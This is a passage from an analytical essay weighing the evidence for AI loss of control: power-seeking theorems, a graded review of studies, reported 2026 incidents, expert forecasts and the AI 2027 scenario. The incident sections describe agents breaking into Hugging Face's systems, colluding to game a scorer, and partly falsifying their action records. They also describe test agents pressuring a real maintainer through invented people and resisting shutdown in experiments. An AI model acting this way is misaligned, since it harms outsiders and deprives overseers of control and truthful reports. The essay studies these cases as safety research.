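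Other defenders have tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. In the best-known attempt, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) define the power of an agent in state *s* as

Power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the state now, and *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward from following the best plan from there. E is the average over the goals the agent might have. *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. An agent that is sure to get a reward of 1 at every later step has a power of exactly 1, so power is roughly the average reward the agent could get in future.

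Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options give an agent more power under most ways of assigning rewards. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and each state has a different reward. If we shuffle the rewards in every possible way, being switched off has the highest reward in one-tenth of the shuffles, and in the rest a far-sighted agent does better by avoiding it.

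Thorstad's first of three objections is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, not about disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to gather resources at others' expense. Power in their sense is also compatible with wanting to save the whales. Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, points out that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to deal with.

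Thorstad then imagines replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 91 states and there are nine others, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 91 per cent of the shuffles. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. Either this is true and the danger is easy to avoid, or an intelligent agent would see that the 91 states are much the same, and we can't predict what it will do by counting states.

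His last objection is that nobody gets their values by shuffling. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her does not have that preference by luck. If blackmail and murder are added to the list of things that person could do to her, more shuffles favour crime, but the person is no more likely to commit a crime. This is the most damaging objection, because an AI system's values also depend on how people train it, and the theorem leaves training out.

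Someone who shares Carlsmith's worry could reply that Thorstad is asking for too much. Step 4 says that *some* misaligned systems will seek power, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents. If companies trained 100 systems independently and each had a 1 per cent chance of being dangerously misaligned, the chance that at least one would be is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent.

This reply has limits. Thousands of copies of one model do not count as independent systems, and a single dangerous system might face many others helping people to stop it. The 1 per cent figure would also need evidence. But Thorstad's objections do not rule out that a few exceptions would be enough.

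A better reply is that a system can know what is right without doing it. GPT-4o's answer shows that it could recognise a moral reason in a short conversation. The answer is much weaker evidence of what a system would do during days of unsupervised work on a task it could not complete honestly, which needs to be tested by experiment.

### How good are the experiments?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades 19 studies of eight properties that writers on the subject consider necessary for loss of control. It covers systems that actively resist human oversight, but not the possibility that people might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer supervise them.

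The studies gave them little basis for estimating probabilities, so they judged how plausible each property was from the quality of the evidence and whether it pointed for or against the property. Three raters assessed whether each study really measured the property, whether it covered all of it, and whether the results would hold outside the experiment. They rated the study "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on each question, and the majority decided.

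A study's evidence counted as speculative if any of its ratings was "insufficient." Otherwise, if most ratings were "caution," the property counted as weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on whether the evidence supported or opposed it. If most were "reasonable," it counted as highly plausible or highly implausible. The raters then combined the studies of each property. They called a property highly plausible only if at least one study reached that level and none provided evidence against it, and speculative if weak studies conflicted in roughly equal numbers.

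| Property | Studies for and against | Rating | Range with stricter or more generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and acting independently | 3 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation: learning a goal that fits only the training | 1 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
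| Persuasion: changing people's minds | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting a badly specified reward | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: using knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
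| Strategic deception: creating false beliefs to achieve something | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

The experiments on self-preservation show why the ratings are low. Lynch and colleagues put 16 models into invented crises in which a harmful action was the only way to preserve the model's goal. Many models took that action, but they may have been solving the puzzle or playing a role. The evidence on reward hacking has a similar weakness. Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at, and some models then rewrote the program that calculated their reward without being trained to. This happened in less than 1 per cent of attempts, but further training did not eliminate it. Nobody knows whether ordinary training would produce the same behaviour.

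Uuk and colleagues summarise the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This seems generous, because if all eight properties are necessary, the case for loss of control can be no stronger than the case for the weakest one, and one is speculative while another is weakly implausible. They say they are describing the general state of the evidence, not combining the ratings, but readers could easily miss the difference.

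All three raters worked for the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter, and they could read assessments by AI models while scoring. They also favoured influential studies, so they probably included too many striking positive results. Even so, no property received the top rating, and no study received a "reasonable" rating for whether its results would hold outside the experiment. The raters published their rules, so a sceptic can rescore the studies.

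For the most dangerous properties, such evidence may be impossible to get responsibly. Nobody should test whether a system can spread across the internet by letting it try. The limits of safe experiments may therefore explain why the evidence is weak, but they don't make it stronger. The studies also tested systems available up to mid-2025, and events a year later provided a different kind of evidence.

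### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on computer security problems. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the problems were impossible to solve in the intended way, though they had not meant them to be.

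OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some of them found a way to use a shared system as a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had been given impossible problems and looked for a way to trick the program that scored their work. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scoring worked. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them took part.

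Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the hidden data. They kept going because they reasoned that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. It did not, so much of their later effort was unnecessary.

The records of the agents' reasoning weaken Thorstad's point about moral understanding. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the group's research into cheating. Their instructions also clearly stated which method they had to use. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained some false entries, all small tests. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents were trying to fool the scoring program and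 only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, but with its filters against dangerous cyber activity turned off. The investigators read about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long or nearly so, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Those agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had misled them. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without disclosing it.

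### The British tests

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar problem in its own tests. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated computer networks, with access to the open internet and the developers' filters turned off. In 10 of the runs, agents took actions outside the test that targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

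In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, but he refused. Scientific American reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

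| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These percentages are not reliable estimates of how often the models misbehave. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

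In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the problem without exceeding its task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them not to deceive people or misuse the internet, because it had not thought such instructions necessary for models with safety training. The agents used internet access that AISI had given them, and did not break out of the isolated environment that protected AISI's own systems.

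### Early cases or ordinary failures?

One reading is that these incidents were early cases of the behaviour people fear. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes the Hugging Face attack as the first known case of a company losing control of its AI systems so badly that they did something that would be a serious felony if a human did it. The agents gained access to other people's computers, recruited allies and experimented with hiding evidence, all to pass a test. Instrumental convergence predicts such behaviour even from agents whose goals are not harmful in themselves. AISI says that deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing a task, and that such behaviour had been largely theoretical until recently.

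The other reading is that people made ordinary mistakes in specifying tasks and containing the systems. They set impossible problems, turned off filters and left agents with more access than they needed. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the result "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. On this reading, harm is to be expected when safeguards are removed, and it does not show that a system is trying to escape. If that is right, better tasks, tighter limits and live monitoring would solve most of the problem.

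The systems did stop, but not always because their operators were in control. AISI ended every run within an hour of its security alert, though the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In the meantime, the agents had broken into more of OpenAI's own systems.

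Uuk and colleagues cite a scale for loss of control by Stix and colleagues (2025). A "deviation" does little harm and is easy to end, "bounded" loss of control does serious harm but people can still end it, and "strict" loss of control does serious harm and is very hard to end. AISI's case looks like a deviation, and the Hugging Face attack was at most bounded. Fears about superintelligent AI concern strict loss of control, so the two readings differ over whether more capable systems would turn the milder kinds into strict loss of control.

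The incidents are good evidence that some agents pursue access and resources that help with a task, even against clear instructions. That supports a modest form of instrumental convergence. The incidents are not evidence of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because the agents' aims remained narrow and none of their known reasoning was about ruling people.

### What would tell the readings apart?

Researchers could repeat the tests with problems that agents can solve honestly and explicit rules against deceiving people or attacking outsiders. If the misconduct almost disappeared, bad specification would be the better explanation. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's agents broke a clear rule about method, but many of them had impossible problems. Some of AISI's agents had solvable problems but no rule against what they did.

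A more direct test would be to order an agent to stop halfway through a task, in a sealed environment where it appeared able to ignore the order. Ending the run from outside does not show whether the agent would have obeyed an order to stop. An agent that repeatedly hid, copied itself or delayed the shutdown would be much closer to the feared system than one that cheated and then stopped when told.

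It would also help to know whether agents keep gathering power once it is no longer useful for their task. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ended their own runs to send the others information about the scoring program. This counts against the idea that they valued survival for its own sake. But it fits instrumental convergence, under which survival is only a means to a goal, and an agent may give it up if that serves the goal better.

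AISI also has mixed evidence on whether its agents knew that their targets were real, and cannot say when they understood this. Their conduct in tests would be less alarming if they behaved well whenever they had clear evidence that real people were involved. It would be more alarming if they did so only when they recognised a test, because good results would then be poor evidence of how they behaved elsewhere.

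The most informative evidence may come from training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's remedies would address its causes. These would look like ordinary engineering failures if developers could find the cause, remove it and show that the improvement lasted in unfamiliar situations and more capable systems. But if each remedy worked only until the next, more capable system found a way around it, the case for fearing a loss of control would be much stronger. The investigation at OpenAI could not settle this because its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse.

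## Can expert forecasts stand in for evidence?

Experiments have not settled whether people could build a superintelligent system or keep control of it, so many people ask experts how likely a disaster is. An expert's estimate is called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term was mostly insiders' jargon until September 2026, when a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon spread widely online. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then learned that leading AI researchers routinely debate the chance of human extinction, with estimates of 10 per cent, 20 per cent or far more. Geoffrey Hinton recently called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

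The 10 per cent may be only a guess. If it were well supported, few people would insist on seeing a development pathway before acting.

### Why AI is unlike an asteroid

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that these figures are guesses. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways. She can point to past cases, as an insurer does with the accident records of similar drivers. She can deduce the probability from a theory, as with a fair die. Or she can offer a subjective probability, which rests on her own judgement, and ask people to trust it.

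Estimates of the risk from an asteroid strike rest on both observation and theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to larger impacts that nobody has seen. Suppose, for illustration, that impacts of a certain energy happen once a century and that each tenfold rise in energy makes them five times rarer. An impact with a thousand times the energy would then happen about once in 100 × 5³ = 12,500 years. Physics and data from nuclear weapons tests show how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture around the world.

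Extinction caused by AI has no such record. Forecasters have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases can be used to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that this is a matter of degree, since no event is exactly like the ones before it. The attacks by AI agents in July 2026 are more like an AI-caused extinction than the industrial revolution is, but nobody can estimate a rate of extinction from a few contained incidents.

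Forecasters also lack a theory to work from. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it would be about as much as a human brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AGI.

That leaves subjective probabilities, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Policymakers are used to figures from tested methods, so they may give a guess the same respect when it is given as a percentage. In 2026 the pair republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, writing in a preface that current estimates are "no more rigorous" than those of 2024. They do not oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises one of the panels described below.

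### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator?

A forecaster who cannot explain her estimate might still earn trust by forecasting other events accurately, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent record would not show whether she exaggerates very small risks.

They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports any probability below 1 per cent as 1 per cent. G would therefore report a one-in-a-million danger as ten thousand times more likely than it is. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so G misreports only one event in a hundred.

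Two common scoring rules barely distinguish a forecast of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent when the event does not happen. Suppose the event's true probability is 0.1 per cent, and that forecaster F gives this figure while forecaster G gives 1 per cent. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and a score closer to zero is better. If the event does not happen, F scores ln 0.999, or about −0.001, and G scores ln 0.99, or about −0.010. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. F scores 0.000001 and G scores 0.0001.

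Such differences are small compared with the effect of luck on ordinary questions. For example, when F correctly gives an event a 30 per cent chance, the logarithmic score is −1.20 if the event happens and −0.36 if it doesn't.

If *ε* is the lowest probability that G will report, here 0.01, then F and G differ on only a fraction *ε* of events. On those events F's average advantage is of the order of *ε* under the logarithmic score and *ε*² under the Brier score. Over all events it shrinks to about

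- *ε*² = 0.0001 under the logarithmic score
- *ε*³ = 0.000001 under the Brier score.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so luck typically shifts an average of *N* scores by √(0.1/*N*). We can be confident that F is better only when this shift is well below F's advantage. Reducing it to about a third of that advantage takes roughly 1/*ε*⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) under the logarithmic score and 1/*ε*⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier score.

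The totals are so large partly because F and G forecast different events in this example. If they forecast the same events, their scores would be identical on 99 in 100, and most of the luck would cancel out. About 100,000 events would then be enough under either rule. Around 1,000 of these would have a probability below 1 per cent, and G would expect ten of them to happen, but on average only five would.

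We could detect the exaggeration even sooner by looking only at G's forecasts of 1 per cent. If G gave that forecast for 300 unrelated one-in-a-million dangers, probably none of them would happen. If G were right, the chance of none happening would be only 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call such exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". But the lack of comparable events is a more serious problem than the scoring rules. Nobody has made 300 forecasts about dangers comparable to extinction from AI and then seen the results, and a forecaster who judged rare floods and bank failures perfectly might still be hopeless at judging superintelligent systems.

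Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under a logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, which no later success can offset. More generally, the rules reward a forecaster for reporting the average of the probabilities she finds plausible. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10, the average is about 3.4 per cent, though the middle figure is only 0.1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor think the middle figure may better express what she believes. But the average is the correct number for calculating expected deaths, so reporting it is hardly an exaggeration.

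### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was the most elaborate attempt to improve on individual guesses. The participants were 89 experts on various dangers and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Both groups worked in teams, wrote out the reasons for their forecasts and tried to change one another's minds.

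Nobody would be alive to be paid for correctly predicting extinction, so the tournament's organisers paid bonuses for arguing persuasively and for accurately predicting what other participants would say. These bonuses reward careful thought if thinking harder brings everyone closer to the truth, but when there is little evidence to think about, participants may do best by guessing which views are fashionable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect forecasts in later tournaments to move towards the figures this one made famous.

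The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, "extinction" included any fall in population to below 5,000. Opinions varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to distinguish from it on a graph.

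Months of argument did not bring the two sides together. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants gave and found ordinary speculation. One was that an AI system might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wipe out humanity by accident. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

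Readers of the announcement raised other reasons for caution. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common. In a related survey of the public, people who gave the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in a million, produced estimates about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, most of whom had settled views or were used to probabilities. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would be larger than the gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates.

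### Newer forecasts of catastrophe

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked them in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to directly cause a disaster by 2100 in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within five years. The median expert puts the chance at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and is only a capable assistant by then, and at 10 per cent if AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

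These are conditional forecasts. Someone who thinks each case equally likely, and ignores everything in between, should put the overall chance at 6 per cent. The gap between the figures doesn't measure how much risk a government would remove by slowing AI, because a world with slow AI progress might differ in other ways, such as stricter laws.

The latest survey by the research group AI Impacts is larger but less up to date. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* came out in September 2026 but reports answers from December 2024. Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. The average was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because some people gave very high figures. In *Which Experts Should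 You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything", noting that a quarter of the researchers said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more.

| Group | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Panel's experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
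| Panel's experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | None | 10% |

The figures in the table can't be read as a trend because they refer to different outcomes. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion survivors. Other studies use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave most of 24 AI risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but the study counted financial losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophic even if nobody died.

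The researchers who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. AI Impacts wrote to almost 20,000 addresses, and about one in ten people answered. It thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups of researchers responded to its previous survey at similar rates. This is mildly reassuring, but worried researchers may still have been more likely to answer than unworried ones in the same group.

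Self-selection might have a large effect on forecasts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend an event at Harvard gave a median answer of around 50 per cent before it began. Their question was adapted from one that AI researchers had answered in 2023, when the figure was 5 per cent. Self-selection may not explain all of the gap, because the wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed.

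Harford describes another approach, in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the worst disaster by 2050 at less than 5 per cent. People will be able to check the forecasts for the smaller disasters. AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but in a test about a year earlier they did much worse on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Their success at ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that they can forecast an event with no precedent.

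### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Forecasts of capability are easier to check, and Narayanan and Kapoor support them if everyone can agree on what counts as success. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, more than 1,300 forecasters gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the figure but considered it nearly useless for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

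The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a more demanding definition. AGI must outperform 90 per cent of professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

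Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the researchers' estimate was a 50 per cent chance by 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do every job, so at least one of these forecasts must be badly wrong.

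Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared forecasts on 38 of the tournament's questions with what happened. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

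The panel made a similar mistake. In late 2025, its median expert expected that the best system in 2026 would solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that an OpenAI model reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, a score the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The panel has done better since. In spring 2026, the median expert expected systems to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, and METR had already measured 3.1 hours by 8 May.

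These mistakes are a good reason to expect capable systems sooner than the same groups predict, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that AGI will arrive by 2100, and a 1 per cent chance that it would then cause extinction. Her overall estimate of extinction from AGI is 0.8 per cent. If surprising test results make her certain that AGI will arrive by 2100, that estimate rises only to 1 per cent, unless the results also change her mind about what AGI would do. They might, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which the panel's members gave as a reason for seeing more danger in the rapid case.

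Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI was, so it did not favour either side of the dispute about extinction. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. The forecasters were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

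### Are the numbers still useful?

A product manager at Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who refuse to state probabilities still make forecasts, but vaguer ones. Twenty-three NATO officers gave widely varying answers when asked what phrases such as "highly unlikely" meant. Numbers also let people track how opinion changes with the evidence. The Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent by 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still arguing that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

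Putting numbers on forecasts can also expose contradictions, as an example in the reply shows by accident. One person puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in a million. She also sees a 1 per cent chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and would raise her estimate to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. These figures put the chance of the attack followed by extinction at 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times her estimate of extinction by any route. Nobody could have noticed this contradiction if she had said only that the danger was negligible.

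This is a good reason to state probabilities, but it does not make them accurate. The question about Ukraine had a deadline about a year away, and forecasters could follow troop movements. People also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, baffled experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent.

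Several readers of the original essay objected that if nobody can justify an estimate of 10 per cent, nobody can justify 0.01 per cent either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, and for now those people rely on high estimates. That may be a sound political principle, but it doesn't make a low estimate more likely to be true. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, so it needs the same support as the forecasts they reject.

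Low forecasts have a further weakness as an argument against regulation. A forecaster may give a low figure because she expects governments to step in before a disaster. If a government then does nothing because her figure is low, it removes the reason for the low figure. Asteroid experts avoid this problem by estimating how often asteroids would hit the Earth if nobody diverted them. It is hard to say what doing nothing would mean for AI, because companies already try to make their products controllable so they can sell them.

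### Starting from the decision

A researcher on risk assessment proposes that people start with the decisions they face instead of asking for one number. For each decision, they should work out how high the probability would have to be to change it, then find the range of plausible estimates. If the whole range lies on one side of that threshold, a more precise estimate is a waste of time. If the threshold falls inside the range, they should work out whether further research is worthwhile and split the question into parts that different specialists can answer.

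Suppose, using invented thresholds, that funding more research on control is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is above 0.1 per cent, and halting the largest training runs is worthwhile only if it is above 2 per cent. The tournament's medians of 0.38 and 3 per cent are both above the first threshold, so experts and superforecasters need not settle their dispute before funding the research. Only one median is above the second threshold, so the two groups would disagree about the halt, and averaging their forecasts would only hide the disagreement.

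More forecasts of AI progress would probably not resolve the dispute between the tournament's most and least worried participants. The two groups agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators, and a follow-up study traced much of their dispute to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Experiments on whether capable agents obey an order to stop would be more useful, because they bear on what such systems would do once built.

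## Can laws and policies rest on scenarios?

Some laws already rest on scenarios. Each year the US Federal Reserve invents a severe recession and estimates how much large American banks would lose in it. Banks with larger estimated losses have to hold more capital, even though the Fed does not expect the recession to happen. But the Fed can model its scenario on real recessions, whereas nobody has any experience of superintelligent AI to draw on.

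### Planning for several futures

Governments that plan with scenarios usually write several and test each plan against all of them, rather than predicting one future and choosing the plan that suits it best.

The British Government Office for Science described five futures in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2023). In one, many people misuse moderately capable AI systems. In another, AI falls short of expectations. Licensing the few companies that train the largest models might help if one of them was about to lose control of a system. It would do little about thousands of criminals using smaller models, and if progress stalled it would be a burden with no benefit. A team that investigates AI incidents would be useful whether the danger was loss of control or misuse, and if progress stalled the government could give its staff other work.

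Planners choose such scenarios because they are useful, not because they are likely. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, prioritised the scenarios most relevant to policymaking when it wrote its own set on advanced AI. If a set contains five scenarios, it therefore does not follow that each has a 20 per cent chance of happening.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applies the same test to plans for AI in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He thinks superintelligence might arrive in 2027, so a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

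### AI 2027

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), was an attempt at prediction. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up AI research. By early 2026, its systems help it make progress on algorithms 50% faster than it would without them. During 2027, they go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything. In one of the story's two endings, the race continues and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, a slowdown lets people keep control.

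The authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on trends in computing power and test scores, about 25 exercises in which people acted out the events, and comments from more than 100 readers. The forecasting company FutureSearch also provided independent forecasts.

They chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year for AGI, although they thought AGI would more likely than not come later. Both can be true because a year with only a 15 per cent chance can still be likelier than any other. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they tried to get the broad outline right but had to fill in details that were individually unlikely, such as the particular goals their AI systems develop, which they gave perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance. Even if a story had ten independent details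 that were each 80 per cent likely, the chance of all ten being right would be only 11 per cent (0.8^10). A law that depended on the details coming true would therefore be unlikely to work.

The main criticism concerns the models behind the dates. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, found many faults in them. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, much of the critique is aimed at a curve in which AI time horizons grow faster than exponentially. On this curve each doubling takes about 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes *T*, an infinite number of doublings takes

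*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*.

If the first doubling takes four months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. We can barely distinguish this curve from steady doubling using early measurements, because the first four doublings take 14 months instead of 16. But 20 doublings take 35 months instead of 80, so the choice of curve changes the forecast by almost four years.

The faster curve is worth considering, because a system that can complete a one-year project may need few new skills to complete a two-year one, but the data could not confirm it. Lifland later released a new version of the model, which titotal thought dealt with only a minority of the objections. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead accepted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a time horizon a system would need to replace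 human programmers, and people strongly disagree about whether the doublings will speed up. The 2027 date was originally based partly on Kokotajlo's own judgement, so the model's faults don't refute it, but they do mean that the model gives it little independent support.

### How the scenario has held up

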